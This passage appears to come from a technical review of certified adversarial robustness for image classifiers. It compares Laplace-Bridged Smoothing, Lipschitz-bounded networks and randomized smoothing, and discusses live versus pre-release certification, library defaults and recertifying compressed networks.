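RRISE and ProxC are fast because their guarantees hold only on average. Two other approaches calculate a separate radius for each input from one network run. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (LBS) replaces the noisy vote with a formula that estimates the vote's result. Lipschitz-bounded networks need no vote because their design limits how much a change in the input can change the output.

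### How Laplace-Bridged Smoothing works

Lin and colleagues designed LBS for networks trained only on clean images and for devices too weak to make thousands of noisy passes. It certifies an input in five steps:

1. Run the network once on the clean input and record its features φ, the numbers that enter the last layer. Also calculate the Jacobian J, a table of how fast each feature changes with each input value.
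2. Approximate the features of a noisy copy as φ + Jε, where ε is the noise. This treats the network up to its last layer as linear.
3. Multiply by the last layer's weights W. The class scores then have approximately a Gaussian distribution with mean Wφ and covariance σ²WJJᵀWᵀ. LBS adds terms for uncertainty about W, which it estimates from the training data.
4. Convert this Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random lists of class probabilities that add up to 1. With K classes, mean scores μ and score variances s, the parameter for class k is α_k = (1/s_k)(1 − 2/K + (e^μ_k/K²)·Σ e^(−μ_j)), where the sum runs over all classes j.
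5. Draw N lists from the Dirichlet distribution and count how often the class with the largest parameter has the highest probability. Calculate a Clopper–Pearson bound from this count and convert it into a radius with σΦ⁻¹.

Each draw in step 5 uses one random number per class and does not run the network, so 100,000 draws take far less computation than 100,000 noisy passes.

### Seconds per certificate

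Lin and colleagues timed LBS on an A100 data-center GPU and two small computers, the Jetson Orin Nano and the Raspberry Pi 4. The Jetson is a robotics module with a small GPU. The Pi is a low-cost computer, and they used only its main processor. The baseline was ordinary smoothing with 100,000 noisy passes, and LBS made 100,000 Dirichlet draws. The ViT Base test used ImageNet, and the others used CIFAR-10. The last two columns show how many ordinary noisy passes would fit into LBS's time and the largest radius those passes could certify at α = 0.001 if all votes agreed.

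| Device and network | Ordinary smoothing | LBS | Speedup | Passes in LBS's time | Their ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, ResNet-110 | 9.8 s | 0.7 s | 14 times | 7,100 | 3.10σ |
| A100, ViT Base | 123.5 s | 10.8 s | 11 times | 8,700 | 3.16σ |
| Jetson Orin Nano, ResNet-110 | 91.8 s | 2.8 s | 33 times | 3,100 | 2.84σ |
| Jetson Orin Nano, SqueezeNet | 33.3 s | 1.2 s | 28 times | 3,600 | 2.89σ |
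| Raspberry Pi 4, SqueezeNet | 690.9 s | 1.4 s | 494 times | 200 | 1.83σ |
| Raspberry Pi 4, ShuffleNet | 240.2 s | 0.9 s | 267 times | 370 | 2.09σ |

None of these times meets a 100-millisecond budget. The 494-fold speedup is large mainly because ordinary certification took more than 11 minutes on the Raspberry Pi. On the A100, ordinary smoothing could certify most useful radii in the time LBS takes, if the developer has trained the network on noisy images. In the same tests, Voráček's betting sequence, which keeps the full guarantee, took 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10, only half a second longer than LBS.

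The paper doesn't make clear whether the reported times include the Jacobian. Lin and colleagues describe the times as end-to-end, and their algorithm calculates the Jacobian in its first step. But their complexity formula, O(K + N), includes only the Dirichlet parameters and draws. Calculating a Jacobian usually takes one backward run of the network per feature, and the standard SqueezeNet has 512 features before its last layer. At the Raspberry Pi's speed of about 7 milliseconds per run, 512 backward runs would take at least 3.5 seconds, more than twice the reported total. The software may use a shortcut that the paper doesn't describe, or the reported time may exclude the Jacobian.

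### Whether the LBS radius is a certificate

The confidence bound in step 5 covers only the random error of the Dirichlet draws. It applies to the top-class probability p_A only if steps 2 to 4 introduce no error. More draws narrow the bound around the approximate probability but can't show whether that probability is right.

Lin and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error of step 4, the conversion from Gaussian to Dirichlet. The limit is proportional to the size of the scores' covariance, but they don't calculate the constant. The algorithm also computes the radius without correcting for this error. The proof assumes a Dirichlet distribution that matches both the averages and the covariances of the class probabilities. Usually none exists, because matching the averages leaves only one adjustable number to fit all the covariances.

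No theorem in the paper covers the linear approximation in step 2, which is accurate only for small noise. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at σ = 0.5 typical noise has a length of about 28. The approximation describes the network's behavior very close to the clean image, but the real vote depends on its outputs about 28 units away.

The accuracy results suggest that this error is very large. The table shows certified accuracy at σ = 0.5.

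| Data set and radius | LBS, clean training | Ordinary smoothing, clean training | Ordinary smoothing, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0 | 85.4% | 8.4% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 81.1% | 0.8% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 75.2% | 0.0% | 21.8% |
| ImageNet, 0 | 67.0% | 0.4% | 56.5% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 58.2% | 0.2% | 45.4% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 46.5% | 0.0% | 34.6% |

LBS and real votes estimate the same probability for networks trained in the same way, and 100,000 real votes measure it to within about half a percentage point. The difference between the first two columns of results therefore casts doubt on LBS's certificates, although Lin and colleagues present it as an advantage. A radius of 1.0 requires the network to return the same class on at least 97.7% of noisy copies. LBS certified 75.2% of CIFAR-10 images at this radius, but real votes confirmed it for none. Even at radius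 zero, the real votes fail to support about nine in ten of LBS's correct certificates.

Training on noise greatly raises the certified accuracy of ordinary smoothing but slightly lowers that of LBS.

The radius doesn't guarantee the class that LBS itself returns either. The smoothing proof applies to one fixed network, but LBS makes a new linear approximation for every input, and the Jacobian can change a lot when the input is altered. The LBS radius is therefore an estimate of robustness, not a certificate in the original sense. Lin and colleagues report no attacks that would test it.

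The results from the small devices have the same weakness. The paper gives their exact accuracies only for a different measure of distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all input values. At a limit of 0.5, accuracy is 83.8% on the Jetson and 85.0% on the Raspberry Pi.

An approximation can support a valid certificate if the radius allows for its error. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (2023) does this for compressed versions of a network that already has a certificate. It uses 1,000 noisy copies of the input to bound how often the compressed network's answer differs from the original's. For eight-bit versions, the average bound was 0.9% on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% on ImageNet. If the original network's p_A is at least 0.95 and the bound is 0.9%, the compressed network's p_A is at least 0.941, and the radius shrinks from 1.64σ to 1.56σ. This takes less computation than a new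 certificate from 100,000 passes, but still far more than one pass.

### Networks that can change only slowly

A network's Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change to its input. If F(x) is the network's list of class scores, then

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for any two inputs. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how a known L gives a certified radius from one run. Let M be the difference between the two highest scores. The smallest change to the scores that closes this gap lowers the first by M/2 and raises the second by M/2, which is a Euclidean distance of M/√2. The input must therefore move by at least

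R = M/(√2·L)

before the answer can change. With L = 1 and a lead of 0.5, the radius is 0.35.

This is a pointwise certificate with no sampling error, and it applies to the answer the live system returns. Every input also takes about the same time to process, so an attacker can't slow the system down with inputs near a threshold.

Randomized smoothing relies on a similar limit on how fast Φ⁻¹(p_A) can change. But a system has to estimate p_A by sampling, whereas it can read the scores of a Lipschitz-bounded network directly.

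The formula is of little use for ordinary networks because their constants are unknown and usually large. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid upper limit, but it is usually far too high. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-56 had a lead of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, yet changing the image by a distance of about 0.07 eliminated that lead. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

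To keep the network's constant small and known, developers usually give each layer a constant of 1. Many use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length. A penalty during training keeps the weights only approximately orthogonal. Other methods calculate permitted weights from unrestricted ones or, as in *LipNeXt*, update the weights in a way that keeps them orthogonal. With most designs, the developer can store the finished weights, so a live run takes little or no extra time compared with an ordinary network of the same size. Training must also produce large leads, because a network with L = 1 and tiny leads has radii that are valid but too small to be useful.

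### Certified accuracy

*LipNeXt*, published in January 2026, reports the following results for its largest networks. The CIFAR networks also trained on artificially generated images.

| Data set | Parameters | Correct | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
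| Tiny ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | not reported | not reported |

On ImageNet, these networks are still clearly less accurate than smoothed ones. At radius 0.14, Zargarbashi and colleagues correctly certified 56.1% of images with a smoothed ResNet-50 and 2,000 passes, compared with 41.2% for *LipNeXt*. For radius 1.0, *LipNeXt* reports a separately trained network that classified 41.0% of images correctly and certified 22.4%. Lin and colleagues' noise-trained baseline certified 34.6% at that radius.

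On CIFAR-10, the difference is smaller. A smoothed network that Voráček and Hein tested had 60.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, while *LipNeXt* reached 55.8% at the slightly smaller radius of 0.42.

A small noisy vote of 100 passes may also match *LipNeXt* on ImageNet at radius 0.14. By the earlier estimate, it would certify 55–60% of images. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' test with 2,000 passes, 80% of the certified images were also classified correctly. If the same share holds for 100 passes, the vote would certify and correctly classify 44–48% of all images.

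One pass of *LipNeXt* also takes more computation than one pass of ResNet-50, which has only about 25 million parameters. The paper reports training speeds but no response times. At two bytes per parameter, the largest network takes up more than four gigabytes, which is more memory than the Raspberry Pi in the LBS tests has.

### Run times for whole scenes

The clearest timings come from semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, 2025) built a Lipschitz-bounded network and tested it on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The network classified and certified a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image in about 0.1 seconds on an A100 GPU.

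One method calculates a radius for each pixel and sorts the pixels from least to most robust. An attacker who can change the image by a total of ε can alter the classes of n pixels only if the squares of the n smallest radii add up to no more than ε². The worst case is the largest n that meets this condition.

At ε = 0.1, the Lipschitz-bounded network guaranteed that at least 81.8% of pixels would keep their correct class. Smoothing guaranteed 83.1% with 80 passes but took 62 seconds per image. At ε = 0.17, the network guaranteed 77.3%, and smoothing guaranteed 84.8% with 120 passes.

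Massena and colleagues describe their method as about 600 times faster than smoothing, but the noisy passes account for little of the difference. Going from 60 to 120 passes added only three seconds, so 60 passes took roughly three of smoothing's 60 seconds. Most of the rest probably goes to statistical tests on a million pixels, which better software could speed up.

The guarantees also cover only very small changes. An attacker reaches ε = 0.1 by changing about 650 of the image's 3.1 million values by one brightness level. In another test, the network marked polyps (small growths in the bowel) in endoscopy images and took about 0.05 seconds per image. At ε = 0.1, the guarantee was only that an attacker could hide at most 61% of the polyp pixels.

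### Software errors and choice of architecture

A deterministic certificate can still be wrong if the software contains errors. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports several errors in the program for an earlier Lipschitz method. The researchers trained an ordinary network to recognize handwritten digits, then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next. The network's answers stayed essentially the same, but the program calculated a Lipschitz constant that was far too small. It reported 98.42% certified accuracy at radius 1.58 on 10,000 test images. The researchers found successful attacks within that radius for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

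They wrote a replacement and used a program verifier to prove its code correct, though some rounding issues remain. Brau and colleagues warn that a common way of estimating a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early overstates the radius. Nobody has measured the risk from errors like these, whereas the failure probability of smoothing is known.

The approach also restricts the choice of architecture. A developer usually has to train a new network, whereas smoothing works with any existing network that tolerates noise. Convolutional networks are the easiest to adapt. For object detection, *LipSSD* (2026) replaces every convolutional block of a standard detector with an orthogonal one.

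Transformers are much harder to bound because their attention layers calculate weights from the input, so the layers' rate of change has no upper limit. Researchers have proposed modified attention layers, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. *LipNeXt* combines information from neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some features one position sideways, up or down, without using attention or convolution. Most vision-language-action models for robots are transformers, so a Lipschitz-bounded version would need a substantially different design.

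## Certifying before release and serving afterwards

Randomized smoothing can protect a live input that has no certificate, contrary to what the case against using it live assumes. The smoothed classifier g is equally stable whether or not anyone calculates a radius. If an attacker alters the photograph from the earlier traffic-light example by less than 0.57, g still returns "traffic light", even if nobody has run CERTIFY on that photograph. The protection comes from the noisy vote, which PREDICT also takes, and CERTIFY measures how far that protection extends.

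### What a live certificate adds

A live system under attack receives an altered input x′ instead of the clean input x. If CERTIFY finds a radius around x′ that is larger than the attacker's change, x lies within that radius, so g returns the same class for both inputs, up to the failure probability α. Otherwise, the system can use a fallback. This check works only if the developer knows a limit on the size of the attacker's changes.

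*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, by Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, was the first paper to propose noise-based certificates, and it describes two uses for them. A system can act only on live predictions that have a certificate, or a developer can certify a test set to find a lower bound on accuracy under attack.

These uses have different drawbacks. Ecosyste.ms' *locuslab/smoothing*, a copy of the instructions for the code that Cohen and colleagues released, lists their ImageNet results. At σ = 0.5, the smoothed classifier is correct on 57% of images. It is correct with a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 46%, and with a certified radius of at least 1.0 on 38%. The table applies these figures to an attacker who can change each image by up to 0.5.

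| | System always returns g's answer | System answers only with a live radius of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without an attack | 57% | 46% |
| Correct under any such attack, at least | 46% | about 38% |
| Images on which an attack could turn a correct answer into a wrong one | up to 11% | none, except when the sampling fails |

The 38% follows from the rule that a change of size δ shortens the true radius by at most δ, so an image with a clean radius of 1.0 keeps a radius of at least 0.5 after the attack. Requiring a live certificate removes the wrong answers that an attack could cause, but also makes the system withhold many correct ones.

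A live certificate also forces the attacker to make larger changes. Suppose the clean input has radius R and the system requires a live radius of r. Then g returns the right class everywhere within R of the clean input, and the system accepts a wrong class only if g returns that class everywhere within r of the altered input. These two regions cannot overlap, so the attacker must move the input by at least R + r. For the traffic light, requiring a live radius of 0.5 raises the minimum change from 0.57 to 1.07.

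*Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) notes that certifiers underestimate robustness, so they can fail to certify an input even when no successful attack on it exists. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' ImageNet test, about 45% of images had no certificate at radius 0.5 with full sampling. A system that needs a live certificate for each answer would have to use its fallback for all of those images.

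### The dispute over certificates and security

*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, ICML 2025) argues that certificates may provide more "security theater" than security, mainly because a certificate doesn't show whether an attacker has altered the input. An altered input can have a certificate for the wrong class, and the certificate's radius then measures how far an attacker would have to move the input to get a different answer. The paper concludes that a missing certificate is the only reliable information a system can act on.

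That conclusion is too strong when the attacker's changes have a known limit. Cullen and colleagues accept that the predicted class then stays constant, but object that it may still be wrong. It may, but if the live radius is larger than the limit, g would have made the same error on the clean input, so an attack did not cause it.

Justifying the limit is harder, because someone who uploads a picture to an online service can change it by any amount. The limit must also use the same distance measure as the certificate. For an ImageNet-sized image, a Euclidean radius of 0.5 covers a change to all 150,528 values only if each value moves by less than about a third of a brightness level. Cullen and colleagues add that standard certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts, which can change many values at once.

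They also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing where no successful attack exists, and therefore recommend giving the radius only to trusted users. This helps against outsiders, but an attacker with a copy of the network can run CERTIFY privately. A service that runs only PREDICT has no radius to reveal, although its abstentions still show which inputs have close votes.

Cullen and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that partial protection is better than none, and they reply that the word "guarantee" may lead organisations to neglect other defences. The second is that today's certificates are for technical users, who understand the limits, and they reply that managers and customers may still misread the certificates. Both replies are predictions about how people will behave, and the paper supports them with comparisons to privacy guarantees but gives no data on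 organisations that use robustness certificates.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) is more favourable to live certificates. It treats them as additional security for a deployed system, which can reject uncertified inputs or send them to a person. But it still contends that certification is mainly useful before release, during training, when it can shape the network itself.

### Four ways to divide the work

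A developer can choose when and which inputs to certify. The table compares four arrangements by what the developer learns about a single live input and about inputs in general.

| Arrangement | A single live input | Inputs in general |
|---|---|---|
| Certify a test set, run PREDICT live | The answer is g's, except with probability α. Its radius is unknown. | A lower bound on g's accuracy under attack |
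| Certify a test set, run f once live | Nothing from the certificates | A bound for g, which the live system doesn't use |
| Certify logged inputs later | Its radius, after the system has acted | The radii of real inputs, including altered ones |
| Certify high-stakes requests live | A radius for selected requests, otherwise the same as with PREDICT | The test-set bound, plus radii for the selected requests |

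**A certified test set with PREDICT.** Certifying a test set before release moves nearly all the computation to a time when latency doesn't matter. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images, which would have taken about 15 hours at 110 seconds each. One H200 at full ResNet-50 throughput would need less than nine minutes. The live system then makes only the passes that PREDICT needs, but with fewer passes it abstains more often and so keeps less of g's accuracy.

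The test result applies to live inputs only if the clean ones resemble the test images. It is also subject to sampling error. If 46% of 500 randomly chosen images are correct and certified, the developer can be 95% confident that the share among similar images is at least about 42%. This average can hide rare but dangerous cases, such as a person lying on the road. The developer can collect a separate test set for each such case and certify it before release. Certifying a thousand images would take about 18 minutes on one H200.

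Certifying a test set with the smoothed classifier and then serving the unsmoothed network, which runs f once on the clean input, is the fastest option, but the certificates don't apply to the network being served. Its accuracy can also be much lower. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* reports the accuracy of the same noise-trained networks with and without smoothing.

| Network and noise level | f alone | Smoothed |
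|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110, σ = 0.25 | 69.0% | 76.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110, σ = 1.0 | 47.0% | 55.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, σ = 0.5 | 24.2% | 63.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, σ = 1.0 | 9.6% | 48.8% |

This is probably because these networks were trained only on noisy images, so clean photographs differ from their training data. A developer could instead serve a second network trained on clean images. It would probably be more accurate, but the certificates would not apply to it.

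**Certifying logged inputs later.** The system stores each input exactly as it arrived, along with the network version and noise level, and another machine runs CERTIFY on it afterwards. A camera recording ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. One H200 would take about 10.6 hours to certify them with 100,000 passes per frame. Certifying a random 1% of them would take about six minutes and estimate the overall share of certified frames to within about five percentage points.

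If that share falls, the developer knows that something has changed, but the cause could be an attack, bad weather or a dirty lens. Cullen and colleagues note that altered inputs may tend to have small radii because they lie close to a boundary, but they call this a heuristic without theoretical support. Late certificates are most useful when the system can undo its actions, so they help a platform that can restore a wrongly removed picture more than a car that has already turned.

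**Certifying high-stakes requests.** A service can run PREDICT on every request and CERTIFY only on those where an error would be serious. If it uses 100 passes for PREDICT and certifies 1% of requests with another 100,000, the average is 1,100 passes per request. One H200 could handle about 86 such requests a second. With 10,000 passes per certificate, the average falls to 200 and the capacity rises to about 473 requests a second. The 100 votes from PREDICT can also serve as CERTIFY's guess at the top class, as long as CERTIFY draws new noise for the bound.

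The certified requests still take much longer than the rest, so the service should run them on separate processors. It also has to choose which requests to certify using information that an attacker cannot control. If a vehicle certifies only images that it classifies as traffic signs, an attacker can avoid the check by making it classify a stop sign as an advertisement. The size of a payment or the car's position on a map is a safer criterion. ProxC's fallback mode selects inputs automatically, but its guarantee holds only on average.

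Lipschitz-bounded networks allow a simpler division of work between the developer and the live system. In Tobler and colleagues' program, the developer calculates the Lipschitz bounds once, and the live system checks each output against them without sampling.

Any live certifier also gives attackers another program to target. Tobler and colleagues found that an earlier Lipschitz certifier approved any output whose class scores were all equal, no matter how large a change the user asked about. Such an output is a tie, so it should never receive a certificate. An attacker who knew the network's weights could search for an input that produced such a tie.

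### Defaults in research code and libraries

Cohen and colleagues' code already separates prediction from certification. In its instructions, the example command for prediction uses 1,000 passes, and the one for certification uses 100 plus 100,000. Both examples process every hundredth image of a stored test set. The instructions list 150 seconds for a certificate, compared with 110 seconds in the paper. As of late 2025, nobody had updated the code since May 2019.

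The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.estimators.certification.randomized_smoothing*, the documentation for a library that IBM created, lists much smaller defaults for prediction.

| Setting | Cohen and colleagues' examples | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox |
|---|---|---|
| Passes for prediction | 1,000 | 32 |
| Passes for the certified bound | 100,000 | no default |
| Noise level σ | 0.5 | 0.1 |
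| Failure probability α | 0.001 | 0.001 |

With 32 votes split between two classes, the test in PREDICT returns a class only if the split is at least 26 to 6. A user who also chose 32 passes for the certified bound could certify a radius of at most 0.86σ, or 0.086 at the default σ of 0.1. The library's σ uses the same units as the input, so if a program stores pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the default noise is a tenth of one brightness level and has almost no effect.

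The library abstains by default and marks an abstention by returning zeros for all classes. Many programs choose the class with the highest score, and common software breaks ties by taking the first class in the list. A program that doesn't check for zeros could therefore treat every abstention as a prediction of the first class.

These defaults reflect what is convenient for experiments, so a developer shouldn't treat them as recommendations for a deployed system. Cullen and colleagues say certification projects are still at a low level of technological readiness. They call for production-quality software and comparisons that report running time, memory use and how well each method runs in parallel.

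### Safety criteria before and after release

Seferis and colleagues describe certification as a step in approving a network for automated driving. The developer collects inputs from the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. CERTIFY finds a radius for each input, and the developer compares the radii with acceptance criteria set in advance. Certifying 10,000 inputs with 100,000 passes each takes a billion passes, or about three hours on one H200 at full ResNet-50 throughput. Using 1,000 passes per input reduces the time to less than two minutes but can't establish the largest radii.

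Seferis and colleagues say that developers should repeat this process whenever they update the network. They describe it as part of continuous assurance, the practice of renewing the evidence for a system's safety throughout its life.

General guidance also covers the period after release. Cullen and colleagues cite ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for information security, and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute. They say both require continuous monitoring and assessment of risk. Neither document specifies a certified radius or a number of noisy passes. Cullen and colleagues suggest that a small organisation might satisfy auditors just by recording certificates, while larger ones would have to decide how a radius should affect their other security checks.

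For continuous monitoring, a developer could certify a test set for each release and later certify a random sample of logged inputs. This provides evidence both before and during operation without adding to live latency. A rule that forbids the system to act on any unverified input would still require a certificate before every answer.

### Certifying again after an update

Developers often compress a network before installing it on a vehicle or robot. Quantization stores its numbers with fewer bits, and pruning removes the weights that seem to matter least. Either change creates a new base classifier that needs its own certificates, because if p_A is close to the value a radius requires, even a few different answers on noisy copies can push it below that value.

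Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to this loss of certified radius. Removing 20% of the weights from the ImageNet network at σ = 0.5 reduced smoothed accuracy only from 63.8% to 63.0%, but the upper bound on how often the two networks disagreed on noisy copies averaged 9%. With that bound, if the original network's p_A is at least 0.95, the pruned network's is guaranteed to be only at least 0.86, and the certified radius falls from 1.64σ to 1.08σ.

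*Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* reduces the computation needed for new certificates by subtracting a bound on this disagreement from the original bound on p_A. While certifying the original network, the developer stores each test image's top class, the lower bound on p_A, the network's answers and the seeds that generated the noise. The compressed network then runs on part of the same noise, and the program compares its answers with the stored ones. If the stored bound is above 0.99 for CIFAR-10 or 0.995 for ImageNet, the method skips the subtraction and calculates a new bound from the compressed network's answers.

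The method needs fewer passes because rates near zero are easier to estimate than rates near one half. In one example, estimating a rate to within half a percentage point takes 41,500 samples if the true rate is 5%, but 216,900 if it is 50%. Reusing the noise also halves the work of measuring disagreement, because the original network doesn't have to run again. The two bounds can fail separately, so their failure probabilities add up to 0.002.

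The researchers measured how much faster their method was than starting over at reaching the same average certified radius. The table shows the average speedups for ResNet-20, a small CIFAR-10 network. The last column is for bfloat16, a 16-bit number format.

| Passes per image for the original certificate | 8-bit, σ = 0.25 | 8-bit, σ = 0.5 | 8-bit, σ = 1.0 | bfloat16, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
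| 10,000 | 1.30 | 1.77 | 2.65 | 1.29 |
| 100,000 | 1.27 | 1.86 | 4.31 | 1.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.15 | 2.25 | 5.85 | 0.93 |

The method ranges from 7% slower than starting over to 5.85 times faster. The gain grows with the noise because more images then have a p_A well below 1, and direct estimation needs many samples for those images. At σ = 0.25, many images have such a high p_A that the method saves few samples.

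The 4.1-times speedup in the summary comes from a larger CIFAR-10 network at σ = 1.0, for which certifying 500 images took 0.71 hours instead of 2.91. On ImageNet at the same noise level, the time fell from 53.9 hours to 40.6, a speedup of only 1.33 times. These times are long partly because the eight-bit networks ran on a CPU instead of a GPU. Heavy pruning can eliminate the speedup. With 20% of the weights removed, certification on ImageNet ran at 0.87 times the original speed at two of the three noise levels, although the paper's text gives 0.99 as the lowest pruning result.

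Incremental certification works best for comparing many compressed versions of one network. Its radius is usually smaller than that of a full new certificate, because it subtracts the whole bound on disagreement between the networks. In a test on ResNet-20, certifying from scratch gave a larger average radius when it used at least about 75% of the original number of passes.

The stored data take up less than two megabytes, and the researchers suggest shipping them with the network so that other developers can compress the network for their own devices and certify the result. But a developer who tries many versions on the same noise and keeps the best may select one that did well partly by chance. The version chosen for release should therefore get a full certification with new noise, which takes minutes or hours at data-center speeds.
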